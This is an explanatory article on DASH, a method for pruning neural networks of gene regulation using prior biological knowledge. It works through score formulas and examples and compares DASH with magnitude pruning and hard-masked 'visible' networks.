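# Pruning neural networks with prior domain knowledge to make them easier to interpret

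## What is pruning, and why add outside knowledge to it?

Pruning is the deletion of connections from a neural network. Engineers mostly do it to save memory and computing time, since a network that has lost most of its connections can often predict almost as well as the full one. Scientists also use pruning to make networks easier to interpret. A network with few connections is easier to read, and if those connections match real relationships in the subject, such as which genes control which, scientists can read those relationships from the network. Ordinary pruning doesn't ensure this match, because its rule for deleting a connection depends only on the network's own numbers. In *Not all tickets are equal*, Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding outside knowledge to the rule, in the form of a table of links that biologists already think likely. They called the method DASH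 (Domain-Aware Sparsity Heuristic) and tried it on models of gene regulation.

### Weights, layers and sparsity

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the activity of 350 genes at some moment, and the output how fast each gene's activity is changing. Hidden units between the input and output each hold an intermediate value. The computer calculates that value by multiplying each input by a number, called the weight of that connection, and adding up the products. It usually also applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, so that the network can represent more than straight-line relationships. A weight of zero has the same effect as having no connection.

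A layer is one such step from a list of values to the next. Its weights form a table with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each input. A layer from 350 genes to 40 hidden units therefore has 14,000 weights, and a second layer from the 40 units back to 350 outputs has another 14,000.

Training starts these weights at random values, then repeatedly compares the network's predictions with measurements and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Plain training rarely drives a weight to exactly zero, so the finished network is dense, with a path from almost every input to almost every output. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. Deleting 25,200 of the 28,000 weights above gives a sparsity of 90%.

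### Deleting the smallest weights

The pruning methods discussed here give each connection a pruning score and delete the connections with the lowest scores. In magnitude pruning, the score is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a weight of −0.8 scores higher than one of 0.3. According to *Pruning as Evolution* (2026), the intuition is that small weights contribute less to the output. If a hidden unit adds 0.9 times one input to 0.01 times another, and the two inputs vary over similar ranges, dropping the second term will hardly change the sum.

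The simplest version prunes only once. It trains the dense network, sets the smallest p% of its weights by magnitude to zero, and then trains the remaining weights a little longer to compensate. The weights can be ranked across the whole network or separately within each layer. A structured variant removes entire hidden units, which leaves a smaller dense network that standard hardware runs efficiently.

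Deleting most of a network at once tends to hurt its accuracy, so iterative magnitude pruning works gradually. It trains the network, deletes a modest share of the smallest remaining weights, retrains, and repeats. A mask, which is a list with a 1 for each kept connection and a 0 for each deleted one, holds the deleted weights at zero. The usual share is 20% per round, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). At that rate, 80% of the weights remain after the first round, 64% after the second, and about 11% after the tenth. Retraining between rounds also changes how the weights rank by size. When two connections carry overlapping information and one is deleted, the other's weight may grow, and the next round ranks it by its new size.

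Versions of the loop differ in where retraining starts. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), retraining continues from the current values of the surviving weights. Other versions first reset those weights to the values they had when training began or soon after. The basic method still works well, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) singles out iterative pruning for consistently recovering the strongest sparse subnetworks.

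Much of the interest in such subnetworks goes back to 2018, when Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. However, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) concluded in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that iterative pruning could not have found the existing tickets without first training the dense network.

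### What a small weight is evidence of

A small weight is decent evidence that removing a connection will barely affect the model's performance, but much weaker evidence that the connection doesn't correspond to a real-world relationship.

Suppose a gene that controls dozens of others stayed at a nearly constant level throughout an experiment. The data would show almost nothing of its influence, so a model could give it weights near zero without losing accuracy, and magnitude pruning would delete it. *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, 2020) found a similar effect in linear models. Under certain statistical conditions, iterative magnitude pruning removes the inputs with the smallest projection onto the data, roughly those that line up with it least. Elesedy wrote at the time that it was not yet known why weight size is a good signal for pruning neural networks.

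The size of a weight also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a two-layer network with no activation function between the layers, we can multiply every weight going into one hidden unit by ten and divide every weight coming out of it by ten without changing any predictions. This changes how the weights rank by size, so magnitude pruning may delete different connections.

Which connections survive pruning also depends partly on chance. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes runs that began from the same initial weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. Different connections survived, which suggests that there may be no single best sparse network to find. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) measures the overlap between runs that shared part of their randomness. In a classifier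 of clothing pictures with 80% of its weights deleted, the surviving connections of two runs generally overlapped by less than 60%. That was more than the about 10% expected by chance, but too little to treat any one set of surviving connections as the answer.

When several pruned networks perform about equally well, an engineer who only needs a small network can use any of them, but the choice matters to anyone who wants to read the connections as facts. Statisticians call the collection of models that perform within a small tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network describes one arbitrary member of that set. A single network can also have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on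 simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found several different internal circuits that reproduced the same behaviour.

### Gene regulation, where the links matter

Cells in one body carry largely the same genes but differ in which ones are active. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this by binding near a gene and raising or lowering its activity. Genes also encode the transcription factors, so genes regulate one another, and a map of which genes affect which others is called a gene regulatory network. *Biologically informed NeuralODEs for genome-wide regulatory dynamics* (Hossain, Fanfani and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 25,000 genes and about 1,600 transcription factors in humans. Multiplying the two gives about 40 million possible links from a factor to a gene.

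In a dense model of gene regulation, every gene slightly influences every other, but biologists expect very few of these influences to be real. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* draws on a large experiment in which researchers disrupted genes one at a time in a line of human blood-forming cells. Only 41% of the 5,247 disruptions significantly affected the activity of any other gene. A typical gene has only a few direct regulators, so a dense model is wrong about the biology even if it predicts well.

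Biologists also want more than good predictions from such a model. Someone looking for a drug target needs to know which regulator to block, so the model's links must be correct.

There is little data for learning how genes regulate each other. Jonas Fischer, one of DASH's developers, told the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that measuring gene regulation is "extremely costly". A well-known yeast experiment measured 3,551 genes at 24 time points, twice over, which gave about 170,000 measurements for 12.6 million possible gene-to-gene links. Human time courses across the whole genome are so rare that researchers often take one sample from each of many patients and order the samples by estimated stage of disease, which is known as pseudotime.

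Such data can fail to identify a single network, even for three genes. In *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study*, FitzGerald, Reich and colleagues (2025) studied three genes that help determine what kind of mouth a small worm develops. They fitted 13,824 regulatory networks to measurements at six time points under three experimental conditions. The data ruled out many of the networks, but families of them fitted acceptably and could not be told apart.

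Insisting on a sparse answer can make it harder to tell which system produced the data, as Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) showed in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*. They studied idealised systems in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the current values, with no noise and with one run observed continuously. Earlier work had established that a single run is enough to recover almost any such system, but that result holds for dense ones. Suppose that two variables in a sparse system have no regulators and never change, one staying at 2 and the other at 1. If a third variable rises at a steady rate, the cause could be the first variable with a weight of 1 or the second with a weight of 2, and observing the run for longer would not distinguish them. Such cases are common in sparse systems. For 350 variables with 99% of the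 possible links absent at random, the paper's formula gives a probability above 99.9% that one run cannot identify the system.

Real gene regulation is neither linear nor noise-free, and its links are not placed at random, so that figure does not apply directly. Runs from different, deliberately chosen starting points would distinguish the two candidate causes, but those are the expensive experiments. Interventions also have limits. Ud-Dean and Gunawan (2014), in *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks*, analysed experiments that switch off one or two genes at a time and record the levels at which the others settle. Even perfect data of this kind typically cannot identify the network unless it has very few links, because a direct effect can look the same as one that passes through a third gene.

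### PHOENIX, the model to be pruned

DASH's main test bed is PHOENIX, a model that Hossain and colleagues built to predict gene activity over time. PHOENIX is a neural ordinary differential equation, which means that the network predicts each gene's current rate of change and a numerical solver adds up those changes to give the activity at later times. The network has two parallel branches of two layers each. The additive branch sums the influences of different regulators. The multiplicative branch sums them on a logarithmic scale and then converts back, so that one regulator can amplify or cancel another. Both use activation functions modelled on the Hill equation, a standard formula for how binding depends on concentration. PHOENIX adds the two outputs, subtracts the gene's current activity, and multiplies the result by a factor that can be zero for a gene whose activity doesn't change.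 The gene-to-gene network can be estimated from the layers' weights by calculating the table D = A₂A₁ + M₂M₁, where A₁ and A₂ are the first and second weight tables of the additive branch, and M₁ and M₂ are those of the multiplicative branch. After rescaling by the gene multipliers, the entry in row i and column j of D approximates how much gene j contributes to the rate of change of gene i. For example, a weight of 0.5 from gene j to a hidden unit and a weight of 0.4 from that unit to gene i add 0.2 to this entry before rescaling.

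The additive branch has no activation function between its layers, so the times-ten rescaling leaves the product A₂A₁ exactly the same. But it changes the ranking of weights by size, which magnitude pruning relies on.

PHOENIX's developers found that their model had many solutions, most of which captured correlations between genes without reflecting how transcription factors are known to work. They added a term to the training that pulls the model towards prior knowledge. In simulations, the version without that term generally predicted better, but its network matched the true one less closely, so prediction error was a bad guide to which network to believe. The added term still left most of the weights in place. PHOENIX never exceeded about 12% sparsity by itself, which left too many connections to trace an influence through it by eye.

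### The proposal

DASH moves the outside knowledge into the pruning step. It keeps the loop of training, deleting and retraining, but scores each connection partly by the size of its weight and partly by how well it fits a prior matrix, a table of how strongly each input is believed to affect each output. For genes, that table can come from DNA, because most transcription factors bind to characteristic sequence patterns, and a scan of the DNA near each gene shows which factors could plausibly act there. A second table can record which factors are believed to act together. A blending weight, λ, sets how much this knowledge counts, from 0 (learned weights only, which is ordinary iterative magnitude pruning) to 1 (prior only).

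The work first circulated in March 2024 as "Not all tickets are equal – and we know it". The title is a criticism of the lottery ticket literature. Among subnetworks that predict equally well, some contradict established biology, and biologists can often say which. In December 2024, the four researchers, from Harvard, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the CISPA Helmholtz Center, presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as "Pruning Neural Network Models for Gene Regulatory Dynamics Using Data and Domain Knowledge".

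Hossain and colleagues claim that the resulting models are sparser, easier to interpret and more robust to noise. Sparsity can be measured by counting zeros, and robustness to noise can be tested in simulations with known answers. Interpretability is harder to judge because much of the evidence for it is the pruned network's agreement with known biology, which also helped decide which connections to keep. The network could agree because the measurements supported those connections, or because the pruning kept them when they were already listed as known.

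## How is a pruning score built from weights and prior knowledge?

In DASH, the score of a connection is a weighted average of two numbers, one from training and one from the prior matrix. For a network with a single layer, Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics*, define the table of scores as

Ω = (1 − λ)·Ŵ + λ·|P|

P is the prior matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and the vertical bars mean the absolute value of each entry. Ŵ is the matrix of learned weights after taking each weight's absolute value and dividing it by the sum of all the absolute values, so the entries of Ŵ add up to 1. λ is the blending weight.

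The pruning loop is the same as in iterative magnitude pruning, except that the computer ranks the connections by Ω in each round. A schedule set in advance determines how many connections to remove and at which epoch (one pass through the training data). P stays the same throughout, while Ŵ changes as the remaining weights adjust to the removal of neighbouring connections.

The score determines only which connections survive, not their weights, so a connection kept because P lists it can still end up with a weight close to zero.

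### A worked example

Take three regulators, numbered 1 to 3, and two genes, X and Y. Suppose that training has produced weights of these sizes:

| | Regulator 1 | Regulator 2 | Regulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gene Y | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The prior lists the links 1→X, 2→X and 3→Y. These have a 1 in P, and the other three connections have a 0. Pruning must remove half of the six connections.

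Magnitude pruning would keep 1→X, 2→Y and 3→Y, which have the largest weights. The prior also lists 1→X and 3→Y. It differs only on regulator 2, where it supports the link to X rather than the link to Y that the measurements support.

The six weights add up to 3, so the normalised weight is 0.7/3 = 0.233 for 2→Y and 0.1/3 = 0.033 for 2→X. Suppose we also scale P to add up to 1, which gives each listed link 1/3. The two scores are equal when

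(1 − λ)·0.233 = (1 − λ)·0.033 + λ/3

which gives λ = 0.375. Above that value, the survivors are exactly the prior's three links. If we leave P as 0s and 1s, the last term becomes λ instead of λ/3, and the switch happens at λ = 1/6, or about 0.167.

At any λ between those two values, the scaling of P decides which network comes out. These are the scores at λ = 0.3, with the survivors in bold:

| Link | Normalised weight | Listed in P? | Score, P scaled to add up to 1 | Score, P as 0s and 1s |
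|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→X | 0.300 | yes | **0.310** | **0.510** |
| 2→X | 0.033 | yes | 0.123 | **0.323** |
| 3→X | 0.167 | no | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 1→Y | 0.067 | no | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 2→Y | 0.233 | no | **0.163** | 0.163 |
| 3→Y | 0.200 | yes | **0.240** | **0.440** |

A listed link with normalised weight a scores higher than an unlisted link with a larger normalised weight b when λ/(1 − λ) is greater than (b − a)/p, where p is the listed link's entry in P.

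### Why λ is not a percentage

The normalised weights always add up to 1, so their average shrinks as the table grows. A one-layer model of 350 genes has 122,500 weights, so the average normalised weight is about 0.000008, and a weight 50 times the average is about 0.0004. If P contains 0s and 1s, every listed link will outrank an unlisted link with that larger weight once λ passes about 0.0004.

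Beyond that point, raising λ to 0.01 or 0.75 changes very little, because every listed link already ranks above every unlisted one and the learned weights only determine the order within each group. If the schedule keeps fewer links than the prior contains, the weights determine which listed links survive. If it keeps more, they determine which unlisted links are also kept. So λ = 0.75 does not necessarily mean that the prior accounts for 75% of the decision.

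Scaling P to add up to 1 only partly fixes this, because each listed link then counts for more when the prior lists fewer links. Suppose the prior lists 1% of the 122,500 possible links. Each listed link then gets 1/1,225, which is 100 times the average normalised weight. At λ = 0.5, an unlisted link would need a weight more than 100 times the average to score higher than a listed link whose own weight was zero. At λ = 0.1, it would still need about 11 times the average.

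Hossain and colleagues explain in detail how they normalise the weights. They describe the P used in their experiments as a table of 0s and 1s and don't mention rescaling it, though their software could do so. Their main experiments use the two-layer formula below, which changes the scale of P, so the 0.0004 threshold doesn't apply to them. The warning about reading λ still does. The best values of λ were 0.75 for both layers on the yeast data, and 0.995 and 0.95 on data from breast cancer patients. Hossain and colleagues take the lower yeast values to mean that the yeast model uses more knowledge from the data. That may be right, but the breast cancer network has about eight times as many weights, and the same λ can have a different effect in tables of different sizes.

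In *COPS*, Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2021) combined several pruning scores by solving a constrained optimisation problem rather than taking a weighted sum. They did this to keep the pruned network from specialising too much on any one score. They pruned image classifiers before training.

### Scores for two layers

In PHOENIX, a regulator's link to a gene passes through hidden units, and its strength comes from the product of the two layers' weight matrices. P describes whole paths from input to output, but pruning needs a score for each connection along the way.

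DASH treats the score tables like weight tables. If Ω₁ holds the first layer's scores and Ω₂ holds the second's, then the product Ω₂Ω₁ should resemble P. Many pairs of tables would satisfy this, so DASH determines Ω₁ first, using the co-regulation matrix C.

With k inputs, m hidden units and r outputs, the tables have these shapes:

| Table | Rows × columns | Size for 350 genes and 40 hidden units |
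|---|---|---|
| Ω₁, scores from inputs to hidden units | m × k | 40 × 350 |
| Ω₂, scores from hidden units to outputs | r × m | 350 × 40 |
| C, which inputs act together | k × k | 350 × 350 |
| P, which inputs affect which outputs | r × k | 350 × 350 |

Each column of Ω₁ shows how strongly one input connects to each hidden unit. The product Ω₁ᵀΩ₁, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, compares these columns in pairs. Its entry for inputs i and j is large when both connect strongly to the same hidden units. DASH aims for Ω₁ᵀΩ₁ = C, so that regulators believed to act together share hidden units.

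The unknown Ω₁ appears twice in that equation, which makes it hard to solve directly. DASH replaces one copy with the scores from the previous round, Ω₁′, so the equation becomes Ω₁′ᵀΩ₁ = C. For 350 genes, this gives 122,500 equations in 14,000 unknowns, so there is usually no exact solution. A pseudo-inverse gives the closest fit, measured by total squared error.

An ordinary inverse exists only for square tables. For a tall table X with independent columns, the left pseudo-inverse is

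PInvL(X) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

and multiplying X by it from the left gives the identity table (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere). Here X is Ω₁′ᵀ, which is k × m. Its left pseudo-inverse is m × k, and multiplying that by C gives another m × k table, the shape that Ω₁ needs. DASH takes absolute values and blends in the learned weights:

Ω₁ = (1 − λ₁)·Ŵ₁ + λ₁·|PInvL(Ω₁′ᵀ)·C|

With Ω₁ settled, the equation Ω₂Ω₁ = P has only Ω₂ left to find. Ω₁ is a wide table, so this step needs the right pseudo-inverse,

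PInvR(X) = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

which gives the identity when it multiplies X from the right. PInvR(Ω₁) is k × m, and P times it is r × m, the shape of Ω₂:

Ω₂ = (1 − λ₂)·Ŵ₂ + λ₂·|P·PInvR(Ω₁)|

Each layer has its own blending weight. DASH then deletes the lowest-scoring connections in each layer. Hossain and colleagues also sketch a version for more than two layers, which a later section covers.

### The example again, with hidden units

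This example has two hidden units, u and v, between the three regulators and the two genes. It uses the same P, and C encodes that regulators 1 and 2 act together while regulator 3 acts alone, so the rows of C are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both λ₁ and λ₂ are set to 1 to show the effect of the prior by itself.

Suppose the starting scores happen to be (2, 1, 0) for the connections into u and (0, 1, 1) for those into v. The first update gives

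- u: 0.56, 0.56, −0.11
- v: 0.22, 0.22, 0.56

and taking absolute values turns −0.11 into 0.11. Regulators 1 and 2 now have identical scores, because their columns in C are identical, and they connect most strongly to u. Regulator 3 connects most strongly to v.

The second-layer formula then gives scores of 1.96 each to u→X and v→Y, 0.39 to v→X and 0.78 to u→Y. Deleting half of the connections in each layer leaves three paths that exactly match the links in the prior: regulators 1 and 2 reach X through u, and regulator 3 reaches Y through v.

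The scores fit the prior much less well than the surviving paths do. P has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The product Ω₂Ω₁ has the rows (1.17, 1.17, 0.43) and (0.87, 0.87, 1.17), so two links absent from the prior have a value of 0.87. The fit was exact before DASH took absolute values in the second layer, because negative scores cancelled the unwanted paths. Without their signs, every path adds to the total. Pruning still gave the right answer here because it depends only on the order of the scores.

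In this example, repeated updates don't bring Ω₁ᵀΩ₁ closer to C, although Hossain and colleagues expect them to. The next update gives (1.96, 1.96, 0.78) for u and (0.39, 0.39, 1.96) for v, the one after that returns to the earlier scores, and the two sets keep alternating. The reason is easier to see with one input, one hidden unit and C = 1, where each new score is 1 divided by the previous one. A starting score of 0.5 becomes 2, then 0.5 again, and so on. Two consecutive scores always multiply to 1, as the equation requires, but neither score squared equals 1.

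In the larger example, the same three first-layer connections have the highest scores in both sets, so deleting half of the connections gives the same result either way. But the lowest score belongs to the connection from regulator 3 to u in one set, and to the connections from regulators 1 and 2 to v in the other.

Blending in the learned weights can damp the swing. With a single connection, the normalised weight is 1, and at λ₁ = 0.75 the scores go from 0.5 to 1.75, 0.68, 1.36 and 0.80, approaching 1. This works because the learned part is about as large as the part from the prior. When the learned part is much smaller, as it can be in a big table, there is little damping, and the balance between weights and prior can then shift from one round to the next even though λ₁ stays the same.

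### Other approximations

Forty hidden units cannot reproduce every 350 × 350 table, because each row of Ω₂Ω₁ is a weighted sum of the 40 rows of Ω₁, and a table of that size can have up to 350 independent rows. The breast cancer network has 300 hidden units for 11,165 genes, so its limit on C is tighter. The limit on P can be looser. In the yeast data, only 105 transcription factors have listed targets, so P has at most 105 independent rows, fewer than the network's 120 hidden units. But DASH fixes Ω₁ before using P, so those 120 units may not fit the links in P.

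Sharing hidden units also creates regulator-gene paths that are not in the prior. If three regulators feed a hidden unit that feeds five genes, the network contains 15 such paths, even if the prior lists only four of them. Deleting one of the eight connections removes several paths at once.

A prior of 0s and 1s doesn't record sign, so a regulator that raises a gene's activity and one that lowers it both get a 1. This does limited harm, since surviving weights can still become positive or negative during training. But real weights can also cancel, for example when one path contributes +0.2 and another −0.2, and non-negative scores can't represent that.

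The starting scores determine which hidden unit each link passes through. Swapping the two starting rows in the example would swap the roles of u and v but leave the regulator-gene links unchanged. In the first version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues set all the starting scores to 1. With more than one hidden unit, the left pseudo-inverse in their formula doesn't exist for a table of all 1s, and the usual generalisation of it would give every hidden unit the same scores from the prior. The final version draws the starting scores at random from a bell curve. The same link can therefore pass through different hidden units in two runs with the same data and prior, so it makes more sense to compare runs by their regulator-gene links than by their individual connections.

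C can also affect whether a regulator stays connected to its targets, because P affects only the second-layer scores. If a regulator's column in C contains only zeros, the prior gives its first-layer connections no support, however many targets P lists for it. Its small first-layer weights are then easy to prune, which removes every path from that regulator.

For the simulated data, Hossain and colleagues built both tables from a single table of links, A, setting P = A and C = AAᵀ. Because the rows of P are target genes, AAᵀ counts the regulators that two genes share. AᵀA would count the targets that two regulators share, which matches the example above. This may only be a slip in the notation, but taken literally, it would give a column of zeros in C to a gene at the top of the hierarchy, which regulates others but has no listed regulators of its own.

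### How the weights of PHOENIX enter the score

DASH scores PHOENIX's additive and multiplicative branches separately, using C for both first layers and P for both second layers.

DASH normalises the first additive table, A₁, by taking absolute values and dividing them by their total. For both second-layer tables, it first multiplies each gene's row by that gene's multiplier, which PHOENIX sets to zero if the gene's activity doesn't change. Connections into such a gene don't affect the predictions, so it makes sense for their learned scores to fall to zero.

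For the first multiplicative table, M₁, whose weights act on a logarithmic scale, Hossain and colleagues describe exponentiating the weights instead of taking their absolute values. Taken literally, this gives weights of 2, 0 and −2 values of 7.4, 1 and 0.14 before division by the total. But a weight of 0 in this branch multiplies the result by 1, which has no effect, while a weight of −2 can have a large effect. The rule would therefore delete strong negative influences before connections that do nothing. If the experiments followed this description, setting λ₁ to 0 does not produce magnitude pruning in this table.

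Dividing by the total doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary scale from the previous section, because it leaves the order of the weights within each table unchanged.

### When to delete, and when to stop

The schedules start with one very large cut and continue with small ones:

| Data | First cut | Later cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 350 and 690 genes | 70% at epoch 3 | 10% every 10 epochs |
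| Human bone marrow, 529 genes | 70% at epoch 3 | 10% every 10 epochs |
| Yeast, 3,551 genes | 90% at epoch 10 | 10% every 20 epochs |
| Breast cancer, 11,165 genes | 90% at epoch 10 | 10% every 20 epochs |

Each later cut appears to remove 10% of the remaining connections, which fits the final sparsities. The breast cancer network ended at 92.71% sparsity, which is what three later cuts would give (10% × 0.9³ = 7.29% of the weights left). The yeast network's 97.18% matches twelve later cuts, and the bone marrow network's 95.95% matches nineteen after its smaller first cut.

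Most of the pruning therefore happens in the first cut. The breast cancer network starts with about 13.4 million weights and loses about 12 million of them at epoch 10, which is 97% of all the connections it ever loses. For yeast, the share is 93%. In the small problems, the first cut comes when the network has seen the training data only two or three times and its weights may still largely reflect their random starting values. The prior has a lot of influence at that stage, and a true link that it omits can be removed before the network has had much chance to learn it from the data. A later section examines this risk.

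Other pruning methods start later. In *Sparse Flows*, Liebenwein, Hasani and colleagues (2021) pruned neural differential equations by magnitude and found it best to train the dense network to or near convergence before the first cut. Hossain and colleagues report that they reached high sparsity with their more aggressive start without harming training. After every cut, they reset the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, to its initial value of 0.001 so that the remaining weights can adjust quickly.

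Training stops after 500 epochs, or earlier if the error on the validation set, data kept aside for such decisions, has not improved for 40 epochs in a row. The paper says this procedure "automatically finds an optimal sparsity level", but the level is optimal only for prediction and only among those the schedule allows. After the first cut, the yeast and breast cancer networks had to stay at least 90% sparse, even if more connections would have lowered the validation error.

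### Choosing λ, and what it costs

Hossain and colleagues choose λ₁ and λ₂ by cross-validation. They train models with different values, compare each model's predictions with measurements left out of its training, and keep the values with the lowest mean squared error. They later check the recovered links against the reference network, but they don't use that network to choose λ₁ and λ₂. This keeps them from picking the values that make the links look right.

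It is less clear how well prediction error identifies the best λ. PHOENIX's developers had already found that better predictions could come with a worse network. The validation sets used to tune λ are also small: 8 patients in the breast cancer data, compared with 170 for training, and about ten of the 160 time courses (6%) in the simulations. With so few examples, the difference in error between two values of λ could easily be noise.

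Calculating the scores once every 10 epochs adds less than 2% to the training time. The pseudo-inverses are quick to compute because they only require inverting m × m matrices, which are 40 × 40 for the 350-gene model. Choosing λ takes much longer because every pair of values needs its own training run. Trying five values for each of the two layers would take 25 runs, or more if each pair is tested on several splits of the data.

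### The two extremes, λ = 0 and λ = 1

When λ = 0, only the learned weights count. The paper describes this setting as equivalent to SparseFlow, Liebenwein and colleagues' method, in the main text, but to iterative magnitude pruning in the appendix. It can't be identical to both, because the paper reports different results for them as separate methods in its experiments.

SparseFlow is probably a closer match to DASH than iterative magnitude pruning is. It deletes a fixed share of the remaining weights, continues training the rest from their current values, and repeats this as long as the validation error keeps falling. Iterative magnitude pruning, as Hossain and colleagues define it, resets the surviving weights to their values from before training, and they describe no such reset for DASH. However, SparseFlow ranks individual weights across the whole network, whereas DASH ranks them within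 each layer and exponentiates the weights in M₁.

At λ = 1, the scores depend only on the prior. We call this prior-only pruning (Hossain and colleagues call it BioPrune). The data still matter in two ways. Training fits the remaining weights to the measurements, and the validation error determines when training stops, which affects how many connections are left.

With one layer and a prior of 0s and 1s, prior-only pruning can't rank links within a group, because all listed links score 1 and all unlisted links score 0. Even a tiny contribution from the weights would break those ties, so λ = 0.999 and λ = 1 can produce quite different networks. With two layers, the pseudo-inverses break most of the ties, partly according to the random starting scores. Prior-only pruning can also keep links that the prior doesn't list, if the schedule stops before removing them all.

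## How does this differ from other ways of building knowledge into a network?

DASH uses prior knowledge when choosing which connections to delete. Other methods use it when preparing the input data, designing the network's architecture, or checking the results after training, the three stages that Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*. Knowledge can also go into the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

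The choice determines which mistakes in the prior the measurements can correct. A prior can list a link that doesn't exist or omit one that does. The example in the previous section may contain both mistakes. Its prior lists the link from regulator 2 to gene X, which had a learned weight of only 0.1, and omits the link from regulator 2 to gene Y, which had a weight of 0.7.

### Hard masks

A hard mask allows only the connections that the prior lists. It works like the masks in iterative pruning, but it comes from the prior and is in place before training begins, so an unlisted connection always has a weight of zero. Researchers often call the result a visible neural network. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) found 86 papers that built networks of this kind. They describe a trade-off in which the network can represent fewer relationships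 but should generalise better if the real relationship is among them.

These networks are called "visible" because their hidden units have names. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit is whatever mixture of inputs proved useful in training. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) describes networks in which every unit represents a gene or protein and every connection a regulatory link documented in a public database.

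One of these networks predicts whether the receptor of a T cell, a type of immune cell, has received a signal. In the cell, the signal passes from the receptor through signalling proteins and transcription factors to the genes. The network runs in the opposite direction because gene activity is what researchers can measure. Its inputs are genes, its hidden units are transcription factors and signalling proteins, and its output is the receptor. After training, Fortelny and Bock convert the connection weights into an importance score for each protein. The network's median accuracy was 0.984 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary networks with the same number of units had medians between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best had 151 times as many connections.

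GenNet (van Hilten, Kushner and colleagues, 2021, *GenNet framework*) applies the same idea to DNA variants, the positions where people's genomes differ. It connects each variant only to its own gene, and some versions also connect each gene only to its pathways, groups of genes that take part in the same process. Its network for predicting schizophrenia had 1,288,701 variants and 21,390 genes. Connecting every variant to every gene would require about 27.6 billion weights, but connecting each variant to one gene requires only about 1.3 million. The mask therefore also makes the network small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

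In *From Latent to Blatant Space*, Lieftinck (2025) groups P-NET, a network for studying prostate cancer, with other networks whose units correspond to database terms and whose connections exist only where the database links those terms. BioVNN, which predicts which genes a cancer cell depends on, takes its connections from Reactome, a database of pathways. According to *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, it slightly outperformed a fully connected network with 193 times as many parameters.

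### What happens when a hard mask is wrong

Training adjusts only the connections that exist, so a hard-masked network cannot learn a link missing from its database, however strongly the measurements support it. Fortelny and Bock acknowledge the design's assumption that researchers have already observed most of the relevant links in some other context.

Leaving out a real link can also distort the links that remain. Suppose gene Y responds to regulator 2 with a strength of 0.7 and to regulator 3 with a strength of 0.6. The two regulators have the same variance, and their correlation is 0.5. If the mask omits regulator 2, the best-fitting weight for regulator 3 is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.95. The network may still predict gene Y fairly well, but the weight for regulator 3 now includes part of regulator 2's effect.

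Something similar happened in GenNet. The annotations didn't include MC1R, the best-known gene for red hair, yet the network for red hair scored 0.93 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Neighbouring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so variants assigned to other genes can carry MC1R's signal. Van Hilten and colleagues used this correlation to identify MC1R as the source, but someone relying only on the gene names in the network would have credited a different gene.

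In other cases, the signal doesn't reach the output. GenNet scored 0.75 for eye colour with gene annotations alone, but 0.50, which is chance, with pathways added. For schizophrenia, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Van Hilten and colleagues attribute the pathway networks' generally weaker results to the many genes that have no pathway annotation. Those genes can't affect the prediction in a network that connects genes to the output only through pathways.

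A wrongly listed link harms predictions less because training can shrink its weight towards zero. But the connection stays in the network, so the network's sparsity reflects the database rather than the measurements. Wrongly listed links are probably common in knowledge-primed networks, which include a link if researchers have documented it in any kind of cell. Hard-masked networks can also give unstable or biased importance scores, which a later section covers.

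### Pruning inside a hard mask

*ParsVNN* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a hard mask and deletes the documented links that contribute least to the predictions. It uses the architecture of DrugCell, a network that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction* (Samal, Loers and colleagues, 2022) describes DrugCell's two parts. One receives the cell's mutations and follows the Gene Ontology, a database that arranges biological processes from narrow to broad. The other receives the drug's chemical structure and is fully connected.

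ParsVNN treats the biological connections and units as candidates for removal. It adds sparsity penalties to the loss, so a connection has to reduce the prediction error enough to offset its penalty. Training uses a proximal method, which alternates between an ordinary training step and a step that applies the penalty and can set weights to exactly zero. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, for example, the second step might move every weight 0.01 closer to zero, stopping at zero, so a weight of 0.05 would become 0.04 and a weight of 0.004 would become 0.

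Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five types of cancer, so the same ontology can produce different connections for each cancer. A plain hard mask would give all five models the same connections. In the example with three regulators, their approach could delete the doubtful link from regulator 2 to gene X but could not add the link from regulator 2 to gene Y.

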